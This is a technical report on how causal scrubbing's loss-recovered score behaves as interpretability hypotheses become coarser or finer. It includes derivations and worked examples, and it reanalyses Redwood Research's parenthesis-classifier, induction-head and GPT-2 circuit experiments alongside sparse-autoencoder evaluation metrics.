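The last term is the mutual information, which measures how much information x and z contain about each other once y is known. It can't be negative, and scrubbing makes it zero because only y constrains the draw of x. The first result fixes H(x) and H(y), so if H(y, z) was already as large as possible, H(x, z) is too. Repeating this step for each node, from the output back to the input, proves the result.

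Maximum entropy makes the swaps as varied as possible, but a critic who chose the worst permitted swaps would do more damage.

### How much resampling a hypothesis permits

Adding up these steps gives a formula for the total entropy, which Redwood Research lists in the appendix as a "Fun Fact":

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(output) + Σ [H(inputs to u) − H(output of u)],

where the sum is over every node u in the tree. Each bracket is the information lost at that node. If a feature keeps only part of what the input contains, the program is free to vary the rest.

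Take the numbers 0 to 7 again, and suppose two branches of the explaining graph compute the same feature from separate copies of the input. The output node reads both and passes the shared value on, so it loses no information. The total is then the entropy of the feature plus the information lost in each branch:

| Feature | Entropy of the feature | Lost in each branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
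| Exact number | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 bits |
| Pair | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits |
| Half | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 bits |
| None | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 bits |

These totals are the base-2 logarithms of 8, 16, 32 and 64, the numbers of permitted swaps in the previous section. Each bit that the feature discards adds one bit of resampling. The exact number discards nothing, so both copies of the input are always the same and only the original 3 bits remain. With no feature, the two copies are independent.

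The logarithm of the number of swaps equals the entropy only if all the swaps are equally likely. "Is the number 0?" permits 50 swaps. The logarithm of 50 is 5.64, but the entropy is 5.46 bits because the program pairs 0 with itself more often than it makes any other single swap. Like counting, entropy doesn't distinguish the halves from the even-or-odd feature, since both get 5 bits.

The formula also works for coarseness in structure. In the previous section's example, two components each represent the half, and the present input can be treated as another branch with the same feature. Keeping the components as separate nodes gives three branches and 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 bits, while combining them into one node gives two branches and 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 bits. These totals match the 128 and 32 combinations counted in that section.

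For the "exceeds 3" hypothesis, if we keep each item's three numbers together, there are four copies of the input, one each for the label, A, B and C. Their total entropy is 9.84 bits. Four independent draws from six items would have 10.34 bits, and an ordinary run has 2.58. The hypothesis therefore removes only about half a bit of the possible variation, mostly by requiring D's answer and the label to occur together as often as they do in the dataset.

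A high total doesn't necessarily mean a demanding test. C contributes 2.58 of those bits whether or not D uses its output. If the researcher split C into two nodes and drew their items separately, the total would rise by another 2.58 bits, even if D used neither output.

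## How the loss-recovered score responds to coarser groups

A scrubbed loss of 0.65 is hard to judge without knowing the intact model's loss, since it is much worse than 0.0003 but almost as good as 0.64. Redwood Research therefore converts the scrubbed loss into a percentage, called loss recovered, that shows where it falls between the intact model's loss and the loss of a model whose answers are unrelated to the questions.

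### Two formulas for the percentage

The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* defines the score as

loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_intact) × 100%.

Researchers compute the randomized baseline, L_random, by shuffling the labels and scoring each of the model's outputs against the label of a random item. This is equivalent to causal scrubbing under the hypothesis that the model's output is unrelated to its input, because that hypothesis allows any output to replace any other. That hypothesis therefore scores 0%, and a hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing under it leaves the loss unchanged.

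In the "exceeds 3" example, the model gives "true" a probability of 90% on three of the six items and 10% on the other three. After shuffling, it gives the correct label a probability of 90% half of the time and 10% the other half, so L_random is 1.20. The scrubbed loss of 0.47 from the previous section equals the intact loss, so it scores 100%. The loss of 0.65 that resulted when D also used C scores 75%.

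For the parenthesis classifier, the researchers used a slightly different formula:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_scrubbed − L_intact) / L_random.

Both formulas start from the rise in loss, but the appendix's formula divides it by L_random − L_intact and the second formula divides it by L_random. They agree if the intact loss is zero or if scrubbing doesn't change the loss. The parenthesis classifier has an intact loss of 0.0003 and a randomized baseline of 4.30, so the choice of formula makes no visible difference to its scores. In the "exceeds 3" example, the second formula gives 85% where the appendix's gives 75%, and it gives shuffled labels 39% when they should get 0%. Language models never have an intact loss close to zero, so the second formula would score a hypothesis too high whenever scrubbing raises the loss. The scores below use the appendix's formula.

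Redwood Research warns that the percentage is "not very meaningful as a fraction". In the appendix, they present it as an aid for comparing losses, note that it can exceed 100% or be negative, and claim only that scores closer to 100% mean predictions more consistent with the model. In their draft, Chan and colleagues skip the percentage and call the plain difference between scrubbed and intact loss a reasonable proxy for a hypothesis's faithfulness. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a later post on how wrong hypotheses can pass, also reports the scrubbed loss itself.

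### What merging classes does to the loss

The effect of merging classes can be worked out exactly for a hypothesis with a single node that corresponds to the model's whole output. This report's derivation, which does not come from Redwood Research, uses squared error, (m − y)², where m is the model's output and y is the label.

In each run, the program compares the label of a reference item x with the output on another item x′ from the same class. Writing E for the average over runs,

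L_scrubbed = E[m(x′)²] + E[y(x)²] − 2E[m(x′)y(x)].

As the previous section showed, x′ has the same distribution as x. The first two terms are therefore the same as in the intact loss, and only the last term can change. Within a class, the program draws x′ independently of x, so the average product of output and label is the product of their class averages. In the intact model it is the average of m(x)y(x), with output and label from the same item. The gap between those two quantities is, by definition, the covariance of m and y within the class. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. So

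L_scrubbed = L_intact + 2 × (average within-class covariance of m and y),

where each class counts in proportion to its share of the dataset.

Putting every item in one class gives the randomized baseline, L_random = L_intact + 2Cov(m, y). The total covariance is the sum of the average covariance within classes and the covariance between the class averages. Substituting all this into the appendix's formula gives

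loss recovered = (between-class covariance) / (total covariance).

The score is the share of the relationship between outputs and labels that remains visible if one knows only which class each item belongs to. (The total has to be positive for this to make sense, but it is for any model that does better than shuffled labels.)

If the model is perfect, m equals y, so the covariance is the variance of y. Merging classes can't reduce the average variance within them, so a coarser grouping can only lower a perfect model's score or leave it the same.

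Take the numbers 0 to 7 again, with a model that correctly outputs its input:

| Feature | Permitted swaps | Variance within classes | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Pair | 16 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 95.2% |
| Half | 32 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 76.2% |
| None | 64 | 5.25 | 10.5 | 0% |

Each row discards one more bit about the number. Discarding the first bit lowers the score by 4.8 points, the second by 19.0 and the last by 76.2. A hypothesis that this model represents only which half of the range the number is in identifies one bit out of three and scores 76.2%. If the numbers ran from 0 to 1,023, the half would be one bit out of ten, and the score would still be 75%. A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the hypothesis captures three quarters of what the model computes.

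### Same number of swaps, different scores

The halves and the even-or-odd feature both permit 32 swaps, but their scores are nowhere near each other:

| Feature | Classes | Permitted swaps | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | {0, 1} {2, 3} {4, 5} {6, 7} | 16 | 95.2% |
| Distance from 3.5 | {0, 7} {1, 6} {2, 5} {3, 4} | 16 | 0% |
| Half | {0, 1, 2, 3} {4, 5, 6, 7} | 32 | 76.2% |
| Even or odd | {0, 2, 4, 6} {1, 3, 5, 7} | 32 | 4.8% |
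| Is the number 0? | {0} {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} | 50 | 33.3% |

The even numbers average 3 and the odd ones average 4, so knowing whether a number is even or odd hardly helps to predict it. Swaps within a class can replace 0 with 6 or 1 with 7, and the scrubbed loss is 10, just below the baseline of 10.5. Grouping by distance from 3.5 scores even worse. It forbids 48 of the 64 swaps, but every class averages 3.5, so the score is the same as with no feature. "Is the number 0?" permits more swaps than any other feature in the table, but it scores better than both parity and distance from 3.5.

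The score therefore depends on which inputs a hypothesis merges as well as how many. For a single node and a perfect model, a hypothesis that is coarser in values never scores higher than a finer one. When neither hypothesis's partition refines the other's, the number of swaps is a poor predictor of which will score better.

Grouping by the label is an extreme case. Suppose the hypothesis is only that the parenthesis classifier's output depends on whether the string is balanced. About 26% of the strings are, so the two classes permit 0.26² + 0.74², or 61%, of all possible swaps. But every string in a class has the same label, so swaps move the model's mistakes from one string to another without changing the average loss, and the score is 100% however the network works. The researchers used this hypothesis as the formal version of the intact model in their table of results.

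### When a coarser hypothesis scores higher

The same algebra shows when merging helps an imperfect model. Let two classes make up shares p and q of the dataset, with average outputs m₁ and m₂ and average labels y₁ and y₂. Merging them changes the scrubbed loss by

2 × pq/(p + q) × (m₁ − m₂)(y₁ − y₂).

For a perfect model, the last two factors are equal, so their product can't be negative. But an imperfect model may give lower outputs to the class with higher labels. The product is then negative, so merging the classes lowers the loss and raises the score.

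For example, suppose a model gets each pair of consecutive numbers the wrong way round. It outputs 1 for 0, 0 for 1, 3 for 2, 2 for 3, and so on. It's always off by one, so its intact loss is 1:

| Feature | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact number | 1 | 100% |
| Pair | 0.5 | 105.3% |
| Half | 2.5 | 84.2% |
| Even or odd | 11 | −5.3% |
| None | 10.5 | 0% |

With pairs, half of the permitted swaps happen to correct the mistake, so the scrubbed model does better than the real one. The pair hypothesis is still false, because it implies that changing 0 to 1 doesn't affect the output, and this model always gives them different outputs. A score above 100% is therefore a reason to suspect that the hypothesis leaves out a systematic error. The even-or-odd feature scores below zero because the model's outputs average 4 on the even numbers and 3 on the odd ones, the reverse of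 the true averages.

The halves give a scrubbed loss of 2.5 for both models, but the score is 84.2% for the imperfect model and 76.2% for the perfect one. The imperfect model starts with a higher loss, so scrubbing increases its loss by less. Comparing percentages across two models can therefore be misleading, even with the same dataset and grouping.

One remedy is to compare the scrubbed output with the model's own output instead of the label. Under squared error, the average distance is twice the within-class variance of the output, and merging classes can't reduce this variance. Grouping by pairs then gives a distance of 0.5 and grouping by exact number gives 0, so the false hypothesis no longer looks like an improvement.

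Redwood Research prefers average loss because the full set of outputs includes noise. A randomly initialised network does nothing interesting, but an explanation that reproduced its outputs would have to account for every arbitrary one. In a reply under the appendix, one author added that loss is meaningful in itself, whereas researchers rarely care about distance from the original outputs for its own sake. I find this argument persuasive for noise but less so for consistent errors like the reversed pairs, which are part of how the model works.

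More recent work on replacement models often makes the other choice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests transcoders, which replace a layer's calculation with one that uses a few active features. It evaluates the altered model as a whole using top-1 accuracy, which depends only on the most likely prediction, and KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The stated reason is that a replacement should be able to explain the behavior on its own.

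### Log loss and several nodes

A similar result holds for the parenthesis classifier, which uses log loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to "balanced", let ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds, and let y be 1 for balanced strings and 0 for the rest. The loss on a string is then ln(1 + e^ℓ) − yℓ. Only the second term combines the output with the label, so scrubbing the output raises the loss by the average within-class covariance of ℓ and y. The score is again the between-class share of the total covariance, but it gives extra weight to strings for which p is near 0 or 1, because their log-odds are large in magnitude.

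With several nodes, the result no longer holds exactly. Swapping the whole output only rearranges outputs that the model gives on real inputs, but swapping activations earlier in the model can produce outputs it doesn't give on any real input. This also changes the first term of the squared-error formula, so a coarser hypothesis can score higher even if the model is perfect.

Suppose a model computes x by adding the outputs of two components, 2x and −x. Hypothesis 1 is that the first component represents only the pair and the second represents the exact number. Hypothesis 2 is coarser, because it treats both components as representing only the pair. When the input is 0 or 1, the possible errors are:

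| | First component | Second component | Possible errors | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | Pair | Exact number | 0 or ±2, equally often | 2.0 | 81.0% |
| Hypothesis 2 | Pair | Pair | 0 or ±2 a quarter of the time each, ±1 otherwise | 1.5 | 85.7% |

The other pairs behave the same way. Hypothesis 2 permits all the swaps that hypothesis 1 does and more, but the extra swaps turn some errors of size 2 into errors of size 1, and squared error weights large errors heavily. For a perfect model with one node, it can be proved that a coarser grouping lowers the score, but for a whole explanation this is an expectation that a researcher has to check.

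### A constant guess does better than 72%

The randomized baseline has a higher loss than a constant guess at the base rate. Because 26% of the strings were balanced, giving "balanced" a probability of 26% every time would produce a loss of 0.573, while shuffling the classifier's labels produces a loss of 4.30.

The difference comes from the model's confidence. After shuffling, its answers still match 61% of the labels, because most strings are unbalanced. On the remaining strings the loss averages about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of 1 in 60,000. A model that gave the same answers with only 99% confidence would have a baseline of about 1.78.

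Redwood Research chose shuffled labels, knowing they give a higher loss than a calibrated guess, because the aim is to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. On this view, the model's confidence is part of what needs explaining, and the model wouldn't make a cautious constant guess if its inputs and outputs were unrelated.

The choice has a large effect on the numbers. Here are three of the published results for the parenthesis classifier, with their scores recalculated against the constant guess:

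| Scrubbed loss | Against shuffled labels | Against a constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

On the published scale, a loss of 0.573 would score 87%. Any hypothesis that scores below 87% has a higher loss than guessing without looking at the string. The "exceeds 3" example has the same problem. Four of its six items are true, so the best constant guess has a loss of 0.64, slightly lower than the 0.65 that scored 75%.

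One author acknowledged this in the comments and regretted leaving the constant guess out of the table, but still considered the explanation meaningful. The swaps keep the model's usual spread of outputs, and the model is very confident, so its wrong answers add a lot to the loss. The author expected the scrubbed model to do much better than a constant guess if its confidence were adjusted to match its actual reliability.

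The accuracy figures support the reply. At a loss of 1.22, the scrubbed model still classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. Keeping only its answers and giving each 82% confidence would lower the loss to 0.47, below the constant guess's 0.573. So the scrubbed outputs contain information about the strings, and the hypothesis has captured something. But the lower loss would close only 18% of the gap between the constant guess and the intact model, a more modest result than 72% suggests. Another commenter replied that one shouldn't expect readers to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without very extensive justification. Reporting both baselines would largely answer that objection.

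Changing the baseline can't change which of two hypotheses scores higher. For a fixed model and dataset, every version of the score falls as the scrubbed loss rises, so a finer hypothesis that scores higher than a coarser one with shuffled labels as the baseline also does so with a constant guess as the baseline. The baseline only changes how large the gap looks. The step from 88% to 93% on one scale is 39 points on the other.

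### Converting loss into training compute

Research on sparse autoencoders has the same difficulty with baselines. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, in the hope that each feature is easy to understand. To test one, researchers replace the model's original activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure the loss. Many then report loss recovered, with zero ablation (setting the activation to zero) as the baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still does so, using the appendix's formula with the zero-ablation loss in place of L_random.

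This baseline is very easy to beat. It usually sets the residual stream to zero, and since the residual stream is the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, this wipes out everything the model has computed so far. If zeroing raised the loss from 2 to 12, an autoencoder that raised it from 2 to 3 would score 90%, even though an increase of 1 seriously degrades a language model.

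*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different scale, based on how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss. Putting an autoencoder with 16 million features into one layer of GPT-4 gave a loss corresponding to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the zero-ablation scale.

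Compute gives a better sense of scale than the percentage of loss recovered because language models improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The last few hundredths of loss take a lot of compute to remove. The percentage treats all reductions as equal, so a small drop in it can represent a large amount of training.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to an explanation of a whole model. They split the weights of a four-layer language model into thousands of simple pieces and trained a function to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each piece is at each position in a text. They then removed or weakened the pieces that the function rated as unimportant. "Pretraining compute recovered" is how far through its original training run, as a percentage, the model first reached the resulting loss. The last column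 of the table below shows what loss recovered would be against a uniform guess over the model's 50,277-token vocabulary, which has a loss of 10.83. That column is not from their paper.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Compute recovered | Loss recovered from a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Less important pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
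| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

The two percentages rank the rows in the same order, but the compute percentage spans 92 points and the ordinary one less than 4. A loss increase of 0.01 near the bottom of the training curve lowers the compute percentage by 17.6 points, while the final increase of 0.08 lowers it by only 3.8. The compute percentage is therefore most sensitive to small imperfections in a nearly complete explanation, which barely change the ordinary percentage.

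Bushnaq and colleagues note that researchers rarely report compute recovered, which makes comparisons difficult. The only other figure they knew of was the 10% for GPT-4, which was for replacing a single layer. They caution that comparing the metric across models assumes the models used their training compute about equally well. To calculate the metric, a researcher needs either saved checkpoints or a reliable curve relating compute to loss, and producing either for a large model takes considerable compute.

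Converting the loss to another scale also doesn't remove the effect of how the researcher made the interventions, because the loss itself depends on the kind of replacement used. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a circuit and replaced everything else in the model. The model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, 5% when they were means and 3% when they were activations from other inputs.

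Causal scrubbing creates a further problem for this scale, because it keeps the trained model's confidence while removing some of the information that justified it. A partly trained model is usually less confident, so it can have a lower loss than a scrubbed model even when its answers are worse. A newly initialised classifier that gave both labels 50% would have a loss of 0.69 on the parenthesis strings. The scrubbed classifier has a higher loss, 1.22, even though it answers 82% of the strings correctly, so the conversion would put it at or below the start of training.

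## What happened to the score in published experiments

Published explanations have many nodes, so only experiments can show whether merging classes lowers their scores. But these experiments seldom changed one thing at a time. A revised hypothesis might merge classes, split a node into several, or move the boundary between two classes, and a change in the score means something different in each case.

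### Counting parentheses

Redwood Research's parenthesis classifier is a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer that reads strings of up to 40 parentheses. The researchers had worked out by hand how they thought the model classified these strings. They then tested that explanation on 2,000 scrubbed inputs, sampled from 100,000 random strings. They left the training data's trickier strings out of the test, partly because it is easier to explain something a model does well.

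Under this explanation, the model works from right to left and tracks what share of the parentheses so far are open. A balanced string must pass two tests. In the count test, the share for the whole string must be exactly one half. In the horizon test, the share must never rise above one half. For example, "())(" passes the count test because it has two of each parenthesis, but it fails the horizon test at the first step because its last parenthesis is open.

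Researchers number attention heads by layer and then within the layer, starting from zero. Head 0.0 supposedly computes the share of open parentheses from each position to the end of the string. The MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, turn these shares into pass or fail results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 pass on the result of the count test, head 2.1 passes on the result of the horizon test, and the final step combines them.

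Here is how the score changed as the researchers revised the hypothesis, with standard errors for the loss:

| Hypothesis | Kind of change | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 represent the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | Starting point | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% |
| Same, but the count test also requires an open first parenthesis | Boundary moved | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% |
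| 93% version, with the inputs to heads 1.0 and 2.0 specified | Finer in structure | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% |
| Same, with a formula for head 0.0's output | Finer in structure | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% |
| 93% version, with head 2.1's input split by position | Finer in structure | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% |
| Same, with a corrected share of open parentheses | Boundary moved | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% |
| Formula and corrected split together | Finer in structure | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% |

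Moving strings such as ")(()" into the class that fails the count test raised the score from 88% to 93%. The loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65, because they could no longer receive activations from strings that start with a closed parenthesis. The loss on unbalanced strings also fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.18, although many of them could now receive those activations. The revised feature therefore seems closer to what the heads compute.

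However, the researchers write that it would not have been clear from the first score of 88% alone that the hypothesis needed improving. Most strings get the same result with or without the extra condition, and causal scrubbing barely penalises a hypothesis for using a feature that is highly correlated with the right one.

### What the counting head adds

Under the next version of the hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 need only head 0.0's output at the first parenthesis, which shows whether the string passes the count test, and the token at that position, which shows whether the parenthesis is open. The program can now take these two inputs from different strings and everything else that feeds into the two heads from random ones. For example, the token might come from a string that starts with an open parenthesis but fails the count test. The score fell from 93% to 88%. Measured in loss, the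 difference is 0.25, about five times its standard error.

To check that head 0.0 mattered on these paths, the researchers also let its output come from any string, and the score fell from 88% to 84%. This is the only comparison in the series that merges two classes and changes nothing else, and the score moved in the expected direction. But the drop is small for the component that supposedly does all the counting, so the 88% score is weak evidence for the claim about head 0.0. The dataset is probably part of the reason, because many features distinguish balanced from unbalanced random strings and the rest of the model can make up for much of what the heads lose.

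The researchers then added a claim about how head 0.0 encodes the share. An open parenthesis and a closed one push its output in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995 (−1 would be exactly opposite). If v_open and v_closed are these two contributions and p is the share of open parentheses, the output should be close to

φ(p) = p · v_open + (1 − p) · v_closed.

The next version of the experiment let the error in this prediction come from any string. The score stayed at 88%, so the formula seems to capture what the later heads use. This result doesn't further support the claim that head 0.0 computes p, since any mistake in that claim would have raised the loss in the previous version.

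### Splitting one head's input by position

The largest single drop came from head 2.1. In the 93% version, the head's entire input came from one string that had the same result on the horizon test as the original string. The researchers then let the input at each position come from a different string, as long as that string matched the original's result at that position. The score fell to 77%.

Balanced strings make up 26% of the dataset but account for 0.94 of the total loss of 0.97. Their loss rose to 3.61 because head 2.1 signals "unbalanced" if it detects a failure anywhere. Some strings pass the horizon test at a position but still carry a sign of imbalance there, because the feature doesn't quite match what the model computes. If 2% of the available strings did so at each position, the chance that at least one of 40 independent draws would set off the head is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%. Splitting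 a node can therefore turn a small inaccuracy in a feature into a large loss, and the size of the loss depends on how many pieces the researcher makes.

While developing this version, the researchers found that the marker at the end of each string carried information about the last parenthesis. They then allowed swaps at that position only between strings with the same last parenthesis. This made the hypothesis finer in values and lowered the loss by about two standard errors.

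They got a bigger improvement by correcting the share. Head 0.0 also pays some attention to parentheses before the current position, so its output depends on a weighted average,

p_adj = b · p_before + (1 − b) · p_after,

where b is the share of attention that goes to earlier positions. Take "((()" at its third position. The rest of the string, "()", is half open, so it passes the original test. The part before it is all open, and if b were 0.2, the corrected share would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which fails. The string is unbalanced, and the correction puts this position in the same class as other positions with signs of imbalance. It raised the score from 77% to 84%.

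The two versions nevertheless give the same final answer on every string, so their explaining graphs are extensionally equivalent. If a string passes the count test, its overall share is one half, so the shares before and after any position are either both one half or on opposite sides of it. Head 0.0 gives the later part more weight than its length alone would, which puts the corrected share on the same side of one half as the later part's share. The original and corrected tests therefore agree on these strings, and all other strings fail the count test in both versions. Causal scrubbing still scores the two graphs seven points apart because their intermediate features sort the strings differently.

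### A more specific hypothesis with a higher score

The researchers also made the 77% version more specific by splitting the input at each position into the terms the model adds together. In one variant, the outputs of layer 0's attention and of the first two MLPs each came from a separate string with the same result on the horizon test. The remaining terms, including the output of layer 1's attention, came from a random string. This hypothesis permits every combination that the 77% version does and many more, yet it scored 84%. A milder variant used only two draws per position, one for the three important terms together and one for the rest, and scored 81%. Its improvement is only about twice the standard error, which leaves some doubt about it, but there is little doubt about the first variant's improvement.

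This probably happens because a string's stray sign of imbalance is spread over several terms, and drawing the terms from different strings dilutes it. To continue the example, suppose three terms carry the sign together in 2% of strings, and head 2.1 reacts only if at least two of the terms at a position have it. If the terms come from one string, the chance that it reacts is still 2% per position and 55% overall. If they come from three strings, the chance falls to about 0.12% per position and 5% overall. Redwood Research's appendix describes the same effect for random noise, which averages out when a program samples two parts of it independently.

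Independent draws had a similar effect elsewhere in the 81% variant. Its layer 1 attention outputs came from a different random string at each position. When the researchers took them all from the same random string, the loss went up, even though this restricted the swaps.

The researchers reject the higher scores. If the terms at a position can come from different strings, they can also come from the same string, and the experiment that took them from the same string scored 77%. I agree that 77% is the fairer figure. A hypothesis that permits a set of swaps shouldn't get credit for doing well on average if the model does worse on a subset that the researcher can easily identify.

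### The complete explanation

Combining the claims about all three heads lowered the score to 72% and gave a higher loss than a constant guess would. Each run used up to 51 strings: four for head 1.0, four for head 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 and one for everything else. The loss of 1.22 was almost exactly the sum of the losses from the two halves of the explanation (0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21), so the errors in the two halves seem to add up without compounding.

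The complete explanation scores 72%, 21 points lower than the best simple one, but it also makes many more claims. The 93% version treats everything upstream of the three heads as a black box, so it would get the same score if those heads received their information from somewhere other than head 0.0. The researchers also think some of the loss comes from treating the path from head 1.1 to head 2.0 as unimportant. They have early evidence that head 1.1 detects some horizon failures and passes this information to head 2.0. Adding this path would make the hypothesis more comprehensive and would probably raise the score.

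### Induction heads

Redwood's other experiment used a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Some of its heads perform induction. For example, if the name "Dursley" (split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley") has already appeared and the text reaches "urs" again, an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the earlier "urs" and predicts it as the next token.

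The researchers identified two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, and tested explanations of them on passages of web text. They scored only predictions that followed a token from a selected list, for which induction is often helpful. The scores were lower when the researchers included all tokens.

A score of 86% for induction heads can't be compared with 88% for parentheses because the baselines differ. The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers ran only the two induction heads on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213, which they used as 0%. The scale therefore covers a difference of 0.053, and a score of 35% corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Shuffling the labels would have given a much higher baseline. If that baseline had been 5, even a loss of 0.213 would have scored 98.9%.

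The hypotheses also have a simpler form, in which every important node represents its exact value and everything else comes from one other text. So at each node, either all inputs count as equivalent or no two do. The researchers also paired each test text with the same other text in every experiment, which made comparisons between hypotheses less noisy but allowed far fewer combinations than the parenthesis tests did.

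An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, attends most to the best matches, and copies a value from them. In the usual account of induction, the query and the value come directly from the tokens. The key comes from a head in layer 0 that attends to the previous token, so that "ley" is marked as following "urs". The researchers tested these three claims separately and then all at once, and did the same for each revision:

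| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | 36% |
| All layer 0 heads contribute, with attention patterns from the other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | 63% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | 77% |
| Four layer 0 heads left intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | 92% |
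| Queries use a simple rule for three of those heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

The last column, which isn't from the original post, multiplies the scores for the three separate claims. The product is within about one percentage point of the combined score for every hypothesis. Subtracting the three shortfalls from 100% works almost as well for the later hypotheses, but it predicts 20% for the usual account, which scored 35%. Multiplication makes sense if induction needs the query, the key and the value all to work, and the scrubs cause failures independently of one another. Three claims can therefore each look acceptable while the explanation they make up fails. Even if each claim scored 90%, the combined score would be only about 73%.

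The low score for the usual account didn't surprise people who knew these heads well. Some people who had co-written an earlier paper on induction heads guessed the combined score roughly correctly when the researchers described the experiment to them.

### Why the researchers preferred 86% to 91%

The first three revisions raised the score by letting more information through. They split classes by changing nodes that accepted activations from any text into nodes that accepted only those from the original text. One would expect this to raise the score whether or not the researcher had understood anything. The rise from 35% to 91% shows which paths carry the information, but the 91% version protects four whole heads from swaps without specifying how they work.

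The researchers were satisfied with the 91% score but thought the hypothesis claimed too little. They had noticed that three of the four heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. In layer 0, attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives the same output as attending to the current one, because no other words have influenced either copy yet. They therefore replaced each head's output with what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus an error term taken from the other text.

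The combined score fell five points to 86%, but this rule, which describes what three heads do, caused very little of the drop. The researchers applied the rule to queries, whose score fell only from 98% to 97%. The score for keys fell from 97% to 91% because the new version no longer exempted a fourth head, the previous-token head, and went back to taking its attention pattern from the other text. Compared with the earlier hypothesis that treated keys the same way, the rule raised the query score from 87% to 97% and the combined score from 76% to 86%.

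I think this was the right choice, but it rests on judgment, because the percentage doesn't show how large a drop is acceptable in exchange for a more specific hypothesis. If the score had fallen to 60%, the researchers would still have had a more specific hypothesis, but they couldn't have decided from the scores alone whether to keep it.

The researchers later recovered some of the lost points by adding a claim about the previous-token head, which doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the apostrophe takes up two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips over them and attends to "I". They labeled a short list of such cases as atypical, including positions just after "a" or "an" and positions at a full stop or "to". They then allowed attention patterns to be swapped only between positions of the same type.

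This revision split one class into two and changed nothing else. The score for keys rose from 91% to 94%, and the combined score from 86% to 89%. This is the clearest published case of a hypothesis becoming finer in values, and it agrees with the general rule. The two classes are still crude, since the head tends to look two tokens back after "a" but not at a full stop. The researchers describe this hypothesis as clearly somewhat wrong.

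### A larger model

Alexandre Variengien applied a similar test to GPT-2-small while working at Redwood Research. He had helped identify the circuit of attention heads that the model uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. He measured the logit difference, which is how much more strongly the model favours the right name than the wrong one. A score of 0% means it favours neither.

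The first experiment ran the attention heads outside the circuit on a sentence with the same wording but different names, and let the MLPs pass on information along every path in the circuit. The model kept 50% of its logit difference. The second experiment preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit and restricted the MLPs to the paths leading into it. Because many more paths were treated as unimportant, more swaps were permitted, and the model kept only 22%.

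The results varied greatly between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien used 100 samples, so the standard errors are about 6 points each, and the 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is in the same direction as the one for induction heads, although the two hypotheses differ in several ways and we can't tell which change lowered the score most.

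The original study of this circuit reported that it retained 87% of the logit difference. That test removed whole components by mean ablation, whereas causal scrubbing resamples individual paths. Variengien thinks both differences lowered the score, so the gap between 87% and 50% can't be attributed to a change in the hypothesis alone. He was left less confident in the explanation than the 87% had made him, but not so doubtful that he strongly questioned the paper's claims.

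Few other results are available for comparison. A reply under Redwood Research's main post mentions other uses on very small models, including a test in which an explanation of modular addition held up "quite well", but gives no scores. A brief search found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 that vary the coarseness of a hypothesis under resampling on larger models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, includes causal scrubbing among ablation methods and describes it as intervening on the parts of a model that the hypothesis doesn't specify. That description omits swaps between inputs that share a feature, which are the swaps that change when a researcher makes a feature coarser.

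### A test where only accuracy changes

In all of these experiments, the researchers were still working out what the model did, so a low score could reflect either an inaccurate hypothesis or a demanding one. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* avoids this problem by testing a program that its authors wrote. The program adds four random digits in a fixed order, keeping a running total. Its answer is always correct, so its loss is 0.

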